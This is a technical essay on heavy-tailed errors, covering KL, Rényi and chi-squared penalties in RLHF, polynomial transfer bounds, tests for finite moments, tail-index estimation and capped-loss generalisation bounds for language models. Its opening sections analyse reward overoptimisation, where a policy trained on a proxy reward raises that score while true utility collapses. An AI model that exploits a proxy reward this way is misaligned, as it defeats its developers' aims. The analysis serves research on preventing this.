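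Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on dialogue, then trained it on the scores of a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters. They evaluated it with a stronger reward model, whose scores stood in for true utility. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. The eighth power turns a sub-Gaussian reward into one with θ = 1/4. They compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 in runs of up to 1,500 steps, testing every 10 steps on 128 held-out prompts.

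With a KL penalty and transformed rewards, the training reward generally kept rising, but the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With the Rényi penalties, that score typically rose and then levelled off. A second experiment, which added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards, showed similar stability for Rényi orders 2 to 10 but had no KL run for comparison.

The design leaves two alternative explanations open. All runs used β = 1, and D_α is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the Rényi runs had a stronger penalty as well as a different one. A larger β might have helped the KL runs. The training algorithm compares four responses to each prompt and, in its usual form, standardises their rewards, so no response can score more than √3 (about 1.7) standard deviations above the group's average. If the experiments used this form, the transformation changed the spacing of the rewards,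 but no single extreme reward could dominate an update.

The main numerical evidence given for heavier tails is the sample average of exp(−0.4U), which rose from 1.8 to about 5.8 million under the eighth power. The exponent is negative, so the increase comes from unusually low rewards, but catastrophic Goodhart requires unusually high ones.

### A chi-squared penalty

The chi-squared divergence gives a direct guarantee about utility. Suppose that Q maximises E_Q[U] − β · χ²(Q‖P), and let σ² be the variance of the error under the base model. Since Q scores at least as well on this objective as P does, its reward gain is at least βχ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error rises by at most σ√χ². Therefore

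E_Q[V] − E_P[V] ≥ βχ² − σ√χ² ≥ −σ²/(4β).

If β = 1 and the error follows a Pareto distribution with index 3, utility falls by at most 0.19. The argument does not require independence or an exponential moment. The penalty grows faster than the largest possible increase in error, whereas a KL penalty does not when the error is heavy-tailed.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this idea when the reward has to be learned from n human comparisons. For a finite class of policies Π, they bound how far their method's policy falls short of any other policy Q′. With a suitable β, the shortfall is at most of order

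M e^(2R) · √( (1 + χ²(Q′‖P)) · log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where true rewards lie between 0 and R, and M limits the differences between the rewards that the policies imply. The method can therefore compete with any policy whose responses the base model produces often enough.

This theorem does assume bounded rewards, because the reward is learned from people's comparisons and not because the distribution changes. In the standard model of comparisons, a response that is better by 10 units loses about once in 22,000 comparisons, and one that is better by 20 units loses about once in 500 million, so comparisons give little information about the size of large differences.

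Huang and colleagues also show that a KL penalty can fail even when rewards are bounded. In their example, a safe response has reward 1/2 and base probability 1/2, and two rare responses each have base probability 1/(2n). One rare response has true reward 1 and the other 0, but neither appears in the data, and the reward model swaps their rewards. For n = 1,000 and β = 0.032, the KL-penalised policy chooses the response with true reward 0 more than 99.9% of the time. Their penalty, which adds a KL term to the chi-squared divergence, reduces this to about 0.8%. A larger β would prevent the KL penalty's failure here, but they construct a more elaborate example in which no β works well.

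In practice, they change one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β log w, where w is the policy's density ratio, as the implied reward, and they replace log w by w + log w. They tested both methods on summarisation with a model of one billion parameters, using GPT-4o to judge the summaries against a baseline:

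| β | Passes through the data | Modified method, win rate | DPO, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting (first row), the difference is within the standard error. The modified method is much less sensitive to a weak penalty or long training, although its penalty is also stronger at the same β.

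Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee that can certify an improvement. They assume only that reward and utility have a positive correlation ρ under the base model. Measure each in its own standard deviations. The reward is then ρ times utility plus an uncorrelated remainder with variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), so any further reward gain must come from utility. If the reward gain is g, the utility gain is at least

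( g − √((1 − ρ²) χ²(Q‖P)) ) / ρ.

For example, with ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a reward gain of 0.9 guarantees a utility gain of at least 0.375. The bound requires finite variances but not independence. In the heavy-tailed example with T = 10⁴, χ² is about a million, so the reward gain doesn't guarantee any utility gain unless the correlation is almost perfect.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the penalties in RLHF. They trained with a small reward model, used a larger one as the true reward, and chose the best penalty strength for each divergence. The base model's true reward was 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. The median over five runs was 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, a difference of about half the standard deviation across the KL runs.

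## Polynomial predictors and targets with light tails

The chi-squared and Rényi penalties keep the target close to the source because the error could have any shape, and might be large only where the source has no data. If the error can take only a few shapes, the target can be much further away. For example, two straight lines that nearly coincide between 0 and 1 cannot be far apart at 2. Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, prove an inequality of this kind for polynomials.

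### The inverse density ratio

Let f be the fitted predictor and f* the true regression function, both polynomials of degree at most d. Their difference h = f − f* is then also a polynomial of degree at most d. With P and Q now standing for distributions of inputs, the source error is E_P[h²] and the target error is E_Q[h²]. If Q is log-concave and the source density never exceeds B times the target density, then

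E_Q[h²] ≤ C_d · B^(2d) · E_P[h²],

where C_d depends only on the degree.

This inequality needs control of dP/dQ, whereas importance weighting needs control of the inverse ratio, w = dQ/dP. The ratio dP/dQ is zero where the target has mass and the source has none, so such regions don't prevent the inequality from applying, though they would rule out any bound that needs a finite moment of w or a finite transfer exponent.

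A distribution is log-concave if its density is proportional to exp(−φ(x)) for some convex function φ, which may be infinite outside a convex region. Normal and exponential distributions are log-concave, as is the uniform distribution on an interval or a convex body. Such a φ eventually rises at least linearly, so a log-concave distribution has a finite exponential moment and so finite power moments of every order. Pareto, Student's t and log-normal distributions are not log-concave. An even mixture of two normal distributions with distant means has light tails but is not log-concave, because its density dips in the middle.

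The inequality covers source and target pairs that importance weighting handles badly. If both distributions are normal with mean zero, and the source has variance 1 and the target variance 4, the weights have infinite variance, but the source density is at most twice the target density. A straight-line error a + bx has mean square a² + b² under the source and a² + 4b² under the target, so the target error is at most four times the source error.

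Now let the source be uniform on [0, 1] and the target uniform on [0, 2]. The usual density ratio is infinite because the source never produces an input above 1, while B is 2. For h(x) = a + bx,

E_P[h²] = a² + ab + b²/3 and E_Q[h²] = a² + 2ab + 4b²/3.

The worst ratio is the smallest λ for which λE_P[h²] − E_Q[h²] is non-negative for every a and b. This is the larger root of λ² − 8λ + 4 = 0, which is 4 + 2√3, or about 7.46. The worst line crosses zero at about 0.42, so it stays small across the source interval and keeps rising up to 2.

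For the same two intervals, the worst ratio grows quickly with the degree. It is about 127 for quadratics and 2,900 for cubics, and each further degree eventually multiplies it by about 34. The exponent 2d on B cannot be lowered, because the ratio is exactly B^(2d) when the source is uniform on [0, 1/B], the target is uniform on [0, 1] and the error is x^d.

### Why a small source error forces a small target error

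The proof rests on an inequality that Anthony Carbery and James Wright published in 2001. In the form that Glazer and Mikulincer (2021), in *Anti-concentration of polynomials*, use, every polynomial h of degree d and every log-concave Q satisfy

Pr_Q( |h| ≤ ε · √(E_Q[h²]) ) ≤ C d ε^(1/d),

with the same constant C in every dimension. A polynomial therefore cannot be tiny, relative to its typical size, on a large part of the space. The function x^d on [0, 1] shows why the exponent is 1/d, since it is below ε for all x below ε^(1/d).

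Let A be the target error. An event's source probability is at most B times its target probability, so the source probability that |h| ≤ ε√A is at most BCdε^(1/d). Setting ε = (2BCd)^(−d) makes this bound 1/2. Then h² > ε²A with source probability at least 1/2, so the source error is at least ε²A/2. Rearranging gives the theorem with C_d = 2(2Cd)^(2d).

Log-concavity makes A finite, which is the moment condition, and stops the polynomial from being close to zero too often. The bound on dP/dQ is less essential. Kalavasis and colleagues also use Hölder's inequality to replace it with a finite moment of dP/dQ, although this requires a higher power. With the second moment, for example, the factor B^(2d) becomes (1 + χ²(P‖Q))^(2d).

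The constant C_d does not depend on the dimension, but B usually does. With 50 independent normal coordinates, source variance 1 and target variance 1.5, B is about 25,000 and B² about 640 million, while the true worst ratio for linear errors is 1.5.

### Going through a third distribution

Neither P nor Q has to be log-concave if some log-concave distribution μ covers both. An ordinary change of measure bounds the target error by the error under μ, and the polynomial inequality bounds the error under μ by the source error. Together they give

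E_Q[h²] ≤ C_d · sup(dQ/dμ) · (sup(dP/dμ))^(2d) · E_P[h²],

and one can choose the μ that makes the right-hand side smallest.

This version works even when source and target do not overlap. If the source is uniform on [0, 1] and the target is uniform on [2, 3], the uniform distribution on [0, 3] can serve as μ. Both ratios are then 3, and for straight lines the factor is 27 times C_1, while the true worst ratio is about 50.

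For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and m, Kalavasis and colleagues build μ by cutting the bell curve at its peak and inserting a flat stretch of length m. The density of each normal is then at most 1 + m/√(2π) times that of μ, so the bound grows only polynomially with the shift. At m = 3, the second moment of the importance weights is about 8,100, but the worst ratio for straight-line errors is 10.9.

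### Heavy-tailed targets

Without a tail condition on the target, the inequality fails. Suppose the source is still uniform on [1, 2], the target is Pareto with minimum 1 and index a ≤ 2d, and the error is h(x) = εx^d. The source error is at most 4^d ε², which can be arbitrarily small, but the target error is ε² times the target's moment of order 2d, which is infinite. This happens even though dP/dQ is at most 2^(a+1)/a, or 4 when a = 2.

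For straight-line errors, the worst ratio increases without limit as the index falls towards 2:

| Target index a | Largest value of dP/dQ | Worst ratio of target to source error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.8 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 27 |
| 2.1 | 4.1 | 210 |
| 2 | 4 | infinite |

The inverse density ratio improves from row to row while the actual transfer gets worse.

For a single pair of distributions, a finite target moment of order 2d can replace log-concavity. Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, calculate the worst ratio directly. They write h as a combination of fixed functions, such as the monomials 1, x, …, x^d, and collect the average products of these functions in one matrix for the source and one for the target. The worst ratio is the largest λ for which some non-zero vector c satisfies

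(target matrix) · c = λ · (source matrix) · c.

The 7.46 above comes from this calculation with two-by-two matrices. For polynomials of degree d, the matrix entries are moments of order up to 2d. If these are finite and no non-zero polynomial of degree d vanishes on the whole source, λ is finite. The Pareto example shows that a finite target moment is also necessary when the source is bounded and the predictors are the full class of polynomials.

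But a bound on moments does not give one constant for all targets. Suppose half of the target's mass is uniform on [0, δ] and half on [1, 1 + δ], and the source is uniform on [0, δ]. Then B = 2 and all the moments stay bounded as δ shrinks. The error h(x) = x has source error δ²/3, while its target error is above 1/2, so the ratio tends to infinity. Log-concavity excludes this target because of the gap between its halves.

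A weaker shape condition can exclude such gaps while allowing power-law tails. Fradelizi (2008), in *Concentration inequalities for s-concave measures of dilations of Borel sets and applications*, studies distributions that include those whose density in n dimensions becomes a convex function when raised to the power −1/(a + n). A Pareto distribution with index a belongs to this class, as does a multivariate t-distribution with a degrees of freedom. If m is the median of |h| and a is at least 1, his inequality for polynomials implies

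Pr_Q( |h| ≤ εm ) ≤ 4ε^(1/d) for 0 < ε < 1.

The heavy tail thus affects only the step from the median to the mean square. Fradelizi's inequality also limits the upper tail of |h|, and for a > 2d it bounds E_Q[h²] by a constant times m². The earlier proof then gives the same factor B^(2d), with a constant that depends on d and a but not on the dimension. For this class, a moment of order above 2d is enough.

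### Inputs that take only two values

When inputs are discrete, the inequality can fail even for bounded data. Let each input be a string of n entries equal to 1 or −1. Let the target be uniform over all strings and the source uniform over those whose first entry is −1. The error h(x) = x₁ + 1 has degree 1 and is zero on every source input, but its mean square under the target is 2. All moments are finite and dP/dQ is at most 2. The inequality fails because h is zero on half of the target, which is impossible for a non-zero polynomial under a distribution with a density.

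Kalavasis and colleagues fix this by limiting how much the error can depend on any one entry. The influence of an entry is the average variance of h when only that entry is redrawn at random. Let the source be the uniform distribution restricted to a set S with target probability α, and scale h so that its variance is 1. If every influence is below a threshold of order (α/d)^(8d), with an unspecified constant inside the bracket, the target error is at most d^(O(d)) · α^(−2d) times the source error. The proof uses a theorem that replacing two-valued inputs with normal variables barely changes the distribution of a low-degree polynomial with small influences. It then applies the Carbery–Wright inequality.

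Ignoring the constant, the threshold is about 1 in 4 billion for α = 1/2 and d = 2, so the error must be spread over a very large number of entries.

They apply the result to a linear predictor whose coefficients are products of trainable weights. In the training data, one entry of the input always equals 1, so its effect cannot be separated from the constant term. Early in training, the errors in many coefficients are of similar size and the condition holds. After a time of at least order log n, the error in the fixed entry's coefficient dominates and the condition fails. The theorem bounds only the ratio of the two errors, and both can be large early in training, so stopping early does not make the predictor accurate.

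### Truncated outcomes and linear attention

The polynomial does not have to be a function of the model's inputs. In truncated regression, an outcome y enters the data only if it falls in some set S, as when a survey omits all incomes above a limit. Suppose that y is normal with variance 1 around the true value f*(x). For a fixed x, the squared prediction error (y − f(x))² is a quadratic polynomial in y, whatever kind of model f is. If S has probability at least α at every x, the source density of y is at most 1/α times its full density. Averaging over the inputs gives

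full squared error ≤ (C/α²) · truncated squared error.

This holds for a neural network as well as for a linear model, and one does not need to know S.

But the guarantee does not remove the bias from truncation. If the true value is always 0 and only positive outcomes enter the data, the best constant prediction for the truncated data is 0.80, with a squared error of 0.36 on those data and 1.64 on all outcomes. The ratio of 4.5 is consistent with the theorem, but more truncated data would not bring the prediction closer to 0.

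The second application concerns in-context learning, in which a trained model infers a new task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains N inputs x_i with outputs w·x_i, and the model predicts w·x for a new input x. The model is a single layer of linear attention, which is a transformer's attention mechanism without the usual softmax normalisation. For fixed trained parameters, the squared error is a polynomial of degree 10 in the entries of the inputs and w. The inequality therefore applies when the distribution of prompts changes, whereas an earlier analysis by Ruiqi Zhang, Spencer Frei and Peter Bartlett required normally distributed training inputs.

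A degree of 10 can make the factor in the bound very large. Suppose a prompt has 20 independent example inputs, and for each of them the source density can be 1.1 times the density under μ. Over the whole prompt the ratio can reach 1.1^20, or about 6.7, and its tenth power is about 190 million. If only the distribution of w changes, only w contributes to the factor, provided that the inputs have log-concave distributions. If only the distribution of the final input changes, only that input contributes, provided that w and the other inputs have log-concave distributions.

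### Polynomials and neural networks outside the training region

Kalavasis and colleagues also trained a degree-20 polynomial and a six-layer ReLU network with 110 units to fit sin(2πx) · sin(2πy) on points from the rectangle [0, 1] × [−1, 1]. (A ReLU unit outputs the larger of zero and its input.) They then plotted both over the square [−5, 5]². Both fitted the function on the rectangle, but only the polynomial reproduced its pattern for some distance outside.

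The inequality explains little of this result. The square has 50 times the area of the rectangle, so B^(2d) is 50^40, or about 10^68. The true function is also not a polynomial. The paper argues that a Taylor polynomial can approximate it closely, but at x = 5 the terms of the Taylor series for sin(2πx) grow until about degree 31, so degree 20 is far too low there. The experiment also compares just one network with one polynomial, by eye, on functions that suit polynomials.

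No similar inequality can hold for ReLU networks as a class. The function max(0, x − 1) is a one-unit network that equals zero on [0, 1] and rises beyond it, so a network can match the true function exactly on the source and still be wrong on the target. This example doesn't show whether training would find such a network. Far enough from the data in any direction, a ReLU network's output follows a straight line, so it cannot continue a curve.

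Wei and colleagues made a broader comparison on five physical systems, training each model on one side of a transition and testing it on the other. The errors below are mean squared errors divided by the variance of the true values in the test region:

| System | Polynomial | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Ferromagnet | 0.048 | 0.20 |
| Superconductor (measured data) | 0.038 | 0.11 |
| Electron coupled to a lattice | 0.0033 | 0.30 |
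| Two-component mixture | 0.0014 | 0.32 |
| Fluid heated from below | 0.032 | 0.018 |

The network did better on the heated fluid because the correct temperature profile on the far side does not change with the strength of the heating, and the network's output also levels off there. On the four systems with an estimated transition point, the polynomial's estimate was off by 0.7% to 5% and the network's by 11% to 34%.

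Their eigenvalue bound needs no target labels. It stayed above the observed ratio of target to source error in all five systems, while the 2024 bound was larger by many orders of magnitude. However, the eigenvalue bound assumes that the error belongs to the chosen class of functions, which is exactly true only for the ferromagnet. Wei and colleagues also add a small constant to the diagonal of the source matrix to stabilise the calculation. This can only lower the computed eigenvalue, so the computed bounds are not strict upper bounds.

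The growth with degree matters less for some functions of many variables. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, bound the ratio of the largest error in the target region to the root mean square error under a uniform source on [−1, 1]. In one variable, with polynomials of degree 20 and target region [−2, 2], the bound is about 5 trillion. But if the function is very smooth and depends less and less on its later variables, a suitable set of k polynomial terms keeps the ratio below √k and still approximates the function well.

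With n noiseless training points, the largest target error then shrinks like n^(1−1/p), up to logarithms. The parameter p lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the later variables matter less. For p = 1/2, the rate is 1/n. The target can be any distribution on a suitable box around the source region, so its moments are automatically finite.

Adcock and colleagues prove almost the same guarantee for neural networks with smooth tanh units. They design these networks to approximate the polynomials, so the result does not cover the networks practitioners usually train.

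## Whether data can show that a moment condition holds

Every moment is finite when the data lie in a bounded box, but a moment condition on unbounded data needs justification. Finite sample moments can't justify it, because every finite sample has finite sample moments of every order, whatever distribution produced it.

Suppose a variable is standard normal, except that with probability one in a million it comes from a Cauchy distribution, which has tail index 1. The mean of this mixture does not exist. Yet 10,000 draws contain a Cauchy draw only about 1% of the time, and half of all Cauchy draws lie between −1 and 1, where they look like any other. Now cut the Cauchy component off at 10¹² in both directions. Every moment becomes finite, but the variance is enormous:

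| Distribution | Mean | Variance | Usual variance of 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 1 | about 1 |
| Normal with rare, cut-off Cauchy draws | 0 | about 640,000 | about 1 |
| Normal with rare Cauchy draws | does not exist | undefined | about 1 |

### What no test can establish

The three distributions produce the same sample in about 99% of cases, so any test's rejection rate differs between them by at most about one percentage point. A test that wrongly declares the mixture's mean finite no more than 5% of the time can therefore recognise the normal distribution's finite mean no more than 6% of the time. Making the Cauchy draws rarer lowers the 6% to 5%, which is no better than guessing. *Testing the finiteness of the support of a distribution* (2012) similarly proves that no test can decide whether a distribution on the whole numbers has finite or infinite support.

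*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) shows that the difficulty extends to the mean itself, even when it exists. The result covers any class of distributions in which every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and every mixture of two members is also a member. If a test of the hypothesis that the mean is 0 rejects with probability at most α under every distribution in the class with mean 0, it also rejects with probability at most α under every other distribution in the class. A 95% confidence interval for the mean that is valid throughout the class must contain any given number with probability at least 95%, whatever the true mean is.

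To see why, suppose the interval is computed from 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with mean 0. Moving one millionth of the probability to the point 10¹⁵ raises the mean to about one billion but leaves 99% of samples unchanged. The interval must contain this new mean in 95% of samples from the altered distribution, so it must also contain it in at least 94% of samples from the original one. Moving less probability to a more distant point can give the same new mean and bring the 94% as close to 95% as we like.

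A numerical bound helps, but assuming that more moments are finite does not. The three conditions hold for the class of distributions with finite variance, the class with finite moments of every order, and even the class of all bounded distributions with no common bound. If the variance is known to be at most 10, however, moving a millionth of the probability to 10¹⁵ would violate that bound, and Chebyshev's inequality gives a valid interval. With a known bounded range, valid intervals can shrink at the usual rate of n^(−1/2), and *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) studies how narrow they can become.

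The value of a moment bound cannot come from the sample alone. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) shows that no quantity computed from the data is an upper confidence bound for the variance at any positive confidence level. Replacing σ² with the sample variance, or m_p with a sample moment, therefore turns a theorem into an approximation whose error has no guaranteed limit.

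### What a sample can still show

Tail probabilities are easier to bound than moments. With 95% confidence, the probability that a new draw exceeds the largest of n earlier ones is at most about 3/n, whatever the distribution. For n = 10,000 that is 0.0003. A mean also depends on how far draws exceed that maximum, which the sample does not bound.

If losses cannot be negative, the data can also establish a lower bound on the risk without any moment condition. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, study the hypothesis that the mean of non-negative variables is at most μ. One of their p-values is

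T(μ) = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∏ 1 / (1 + t(x_i/μ − 1)).

For a fixed t, the product of the terms 1 + t(x_i/μ − 1) has expectation at most 1 under the hypothesis, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. The formula's t depends on the data, so this argument does not apply directly. Wang and Zhao conjectured in 2003 that the p-value is still valid, and Zhu and Duchi prove it.

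For the fifteen losses used earlier to compare estimators, T(1.42) is about 0.05, so the risk is at least 1.42 with 95% confidence. The true risk is 1.67. No similar upper bound exists, because an unseen large loss can always raise the risk.

The lower bound is more useful for rewards. A density ratio times a non-negative reward is non-negative, so the test can use old trajectories to give a lower bound on a new policy's expected reward. The bound of Metelli and colleagues, by contrast, requires the weights to have a finite second moment.

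### The Hill estimator

Any further conclusion about moments needs an assumption about the part of the tail that the sample does not reach. The usual assumption is that the tail eventually follows a power law, up to a slowly varying factor. *Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality* (2020), for example, assumes that the largest of n values grows like n^ξ, so the mean is finite exactly when ξ is below 1. A 2016 test by Trapani, which *Measuring productivity dispersion* (2019) applies to firm data, takes an infinite moment as its null hypothesis and adds artificial randomness to obtain a statistic with a known distribution. Any such test will, 99% of the time, give the same answer on the rare-Cauchy mixture as on normal data.

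The standard estimate of the tail index comes from Hill (1975), in *A simple general approach to inference about the tail of a distribution*. Sort the values from largest to smallest, X₍₁₎ ≥ X₍₂₎ ≥ …, choose a number m of top values, and compute

ξ̂ = (1/m) Σ_{i=1}^{m} log( X₍ᵢ₎ / X₍ₘ₊₁₎ ).

The estimated tail index is 1/ξ̂. The formula works because, if X is Pareto with index a above a threshold u, log(X/u) is exponential with mean 1/a.

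The six largest of the fifteen losses are 38.0, 2.9, 2.3, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.5. With m = 5 the threshold is 1.5, and the logarithms of the five largest losses divided by the threshold are 3.23, 0.66, 0.43, 0.18 and 0.06. Their average is 0.91, so the estimated index is 1/0.91 = 1.1, which would mean infinite variance and a mean that is barely finite. The true index is 2.5. If the largest loss had been 3.5 instead of 38, the estimate would be 2.3. The estimate also depends on m, and is 0.8 for m = 3, 1.4 for m = 10 and 1.7 for m = 14.

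Fifteen top values are far too few to distinguish a tail index of 2.5 from 2. For exact Pareto data, the relative standard error from the top m values is about 1/√m, so separating the two by two standard errors takes about 100 values. Those values must also lie far enough into the tail for the power law to hold. *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017) gives two conditions for consistency, that m grows without limit and that m/n tends to zero, where n is the sample size. If m is too small, the estimate is noisy, and if m is too large, values from the middle of the distribution bias it.

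Analysts usually plot the estimate against m and look for a flat stretch. Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000), in *How to Make a Hill Plot*, found the standard plot less revealing than an alternative of theirs unless the data really are Pareto. There are several ways to misread it:

- A flat stretch can be wrong. *Threshold selection and trimming in extremes* (2019) shows a log-gamma sample whose plot is stable up to about m = 500 but badly biased throughout.
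- A power-law tail need not produce a flat stretch. In the same paper, samples from Student's t and Burr distributions have almost none. Kwa and colleagues took the lack of one in their reward scores as an absence of evidence for heavy tails, which is fair, but it is not evidence of light tails either.
- Infinite variance can look finite. According to *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, the estimator is much too high for stable distributions with an index just below 2.
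- Light tails also produce a number. The top 1% of a large normal sample gives an index of about 8, although every moment is finite.

Automatic methods choose m without judgement by eye, but the sensitivity remains. In a rainfall example from *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026), one procedure selected the top 54 values when it could use all the non-zero data, but the top 20 when its search stopped at 1,000. The two estimates of ξ were still close, at 0.29 and 0.28. *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) proves error bounds for finite samples, but still assumes a power-law tail up to a slowly varying factor.

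The rare-Cauchy mixture meets that assumption with index 1, but the Cauchy component dominates only beyond about 5.3. Getting 100 values that far out takes roughly 400 million draws.

### The Pareto k diagnostic

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) adapts this estimate for practical use in importance weighting. Given S draws and their density ratios, the method fits a generalised Pareto distribution with shape parameter k to the M largest ratios, where M = min(0.2S, 3√S), or 300 for S = 10,000. It then replaces these ratios with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, capped at the largest observed ratio. This reduces the influence of a single extreme weight with less bias than simple truncation usually causes.

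The fitted shape k̂ doubles as a warning. When k is positive it is the reciprocal of the tail index, so moments of order below 1/k are finite and the variance is finite when k is below 1/2. Smoothing extends the usable range beyond 1/2, at a growing cost in data. As a rule of thumb, Vehtari and colleagues put the minimum sample size at 10^(1/(1−k)):

| Shape k | Moments finite below order | Minimum sample size |
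|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 | about 30 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | about 2,200 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 10 billion |

The rule is equivalent to requiring that k̂ be below 1 − 1/log₁₀ S, which is 0.5 for 100 draws and 0.67 for 1,000. The recommended upper limit is 0.7 for any sample size, because above it the bias dominates and the usual standard error no longer reflects the real error. A normal target with twice the source's standard deviation exceeds this limit, with k = 0.75.

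If the loss is unbounded, the diagnostic has to use the weighted loss. In the earlier example with a Pareto source of index 5, a target of index 3 and loss x², the weights alone have k = 0.4 and look safe, but the weighted loss has k = 0.8. Vehtari and colleagues handle this case with a separate k̂ for the product of weight and loss.

The documentation for Stan, a statistical modelling package, includes a test of the diagnostic on 4,000 simulated draws. For Student's t-distributions with 3, 2 and 1.5 degrees of freedom, where k is 0.33, 0.5 and 0.67, the estimates are 0.33, 0.52 and 0.69. For Cauchy draws the estimate is 1.0, while the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 1.5 even though the distribution has no mean. With only 400 draws, the estimate for 2 degrees of freedom falls to 0.48, which would wrongly indicate finite variance. All these samples are transformations of a single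 set of normal draws, so their agreement with the true values is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were independent.

A high k̂ can be a useful warning even when every moment is finite. Vehtari and colleagues took a normal target and a Student's t source with 7 degrees of freedom and the same variance in each coordinate, and drew 10,000 points. The weights are bounded in any number of dimensions, so all their moments are finite, but in 1,024 dimensions the bound is about 2 × 10⁷⁷. By 128 dimensions, all but a few draws had weights of practically zero, and k̂ was high.

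A low k̂ is weaker evidence, because a sample can look thin-tailed when the true tail is thick. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge this, but report seeing it in their applications only with very small samples. Density ratios allow one extra check, because their mean under the source is exactly 1. If both densities are fully known, an average weight well below 1 suggests that the sample has missed part of the target.

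### Bounded by construction

Clipping inputs and outcomes to size B also ensures that a moment condition holds. A loss with growth order q then cannot exceed a constant times 1 + B^q, which makes all its moments finite. The guarantee applies to the clipped data, so it covers the deployed system only if that system clips too.

If losses are capped between 0 and M, Hoeffding's margin is proportional to M, so the data needed for a given margin are proportional to M². For squared loss, M grows like B², so doubling B multiplies the data needed by 16. With M = 10,000, n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the margin is about 122. Once M is known, the sample variance can also be used. Maurer and Pontil's 2009 inequality combines the sample variance with M, and reduces the margin to about 9 if that variance is 1.

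No method can do much better. If a loss of M occurs with probability just under 3/n, it adds almost 3M/n to the risk (3 in this example), yet more than 5% of samples of size n don't contain it. So when all the observed losses are near zero, a valid 95% bound must leave a margin of about 3M/n above their average. A margin of 0.1 requires n to be at least about 30M.

Log loss is a much easier case, because its cap can be small. A language model chooses each token from a finite vocabulary and has finitely many possible inputs, so its log loss has a finite maximum if it never gives a token probability zero. But Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, note that the available limit on the loss grows exponentially with the number of layers and is far too large to use. They instead mix the model's prediction with a uniform one over the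 V tokens:

p̃(token) = (1 − α) · p(token) + α/V.

The loss of the mixed model, in bits per token, is at most log₂(V/α), and it lies in an interval of length

Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α).

With n independent documents and a prior probability π(f) for the trained model, they obtain

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + Δ · √( (log(1/π(f)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The prior gives more probability to models with a shorter compressed description. Since Δ multiplies the whole margin, a smaller α makes the bound looser, while a larger α makes the predictions worse. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens:

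| α | Most that mixing adds to the loss, in bits | Δ, in bits | Data for the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 18.8 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 22.2 | 1.4 times |
| 0.001 | 0.0014 | 25.6 | 1.9 times |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000014 | 35.5 | 3.6 times |

Reducing α by a factor of 100,000 does not even double Δ, because the cap depends on the logarithm of 1/α.

Lotfi and colleagues' best bound for a compressed version of GPT-2 small was 12.12 bits per token. This is informative because uniform guessing scores 15.62, though the model's validation loss was 10.53. Capping the loss makes the theorem apply to the uncompressed model too. That model had a far better validation loss, 4.35, but its bound of 70.76 is too high to be useful, because describing all its parameters takes so many bits.

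Later work uses the same device. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) allows a separate loss range for each token, and *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses the same cap of log₂(V/α). *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) removes the need to search for α by giving a suitable value, roughly C/(1 + C), where C is the factor that multiplies the worst-case loss in the bound. With this α, mixing and capping together add at most C log V + √(2C) to the bound, in natural-log units. For C = 0.01 and GPT-2's vocabulary, this is about 0.25 per token.

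A bound obtained this way limits the risk of the mixed model. The original model can still give some token a probability of almost zero, so the guarantee applies only if developers deploy the mixture.

### A false condition or a useless constant

In the opening table, the finite-variance condition is true for the middle distribution and false for the last. More data will eventually make the condition useful for the middle distribution, but never for the last. At n = 10,000 this difference hardly matters, because Chebyshev's inequality at 95% confidence still allows an error of about 36 for the middle distribution. A reader who relied on the sample variance would expect an error of 0.04.

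A paper can help its readers by stating the condition as a number and explaining where the number comes from. For example, if a paper states that the second moment is at most 20 because the software clips every loss at 4.4, readers can check this in the code. Assuming only that the second moment is finite gives readers no such claim to check and doesn't determine the size of the bound. The paper should report the bound at the actual sample size, next to the score of a trivial method, as Lotfi and colleagues do in their comparison with uniform guessing.

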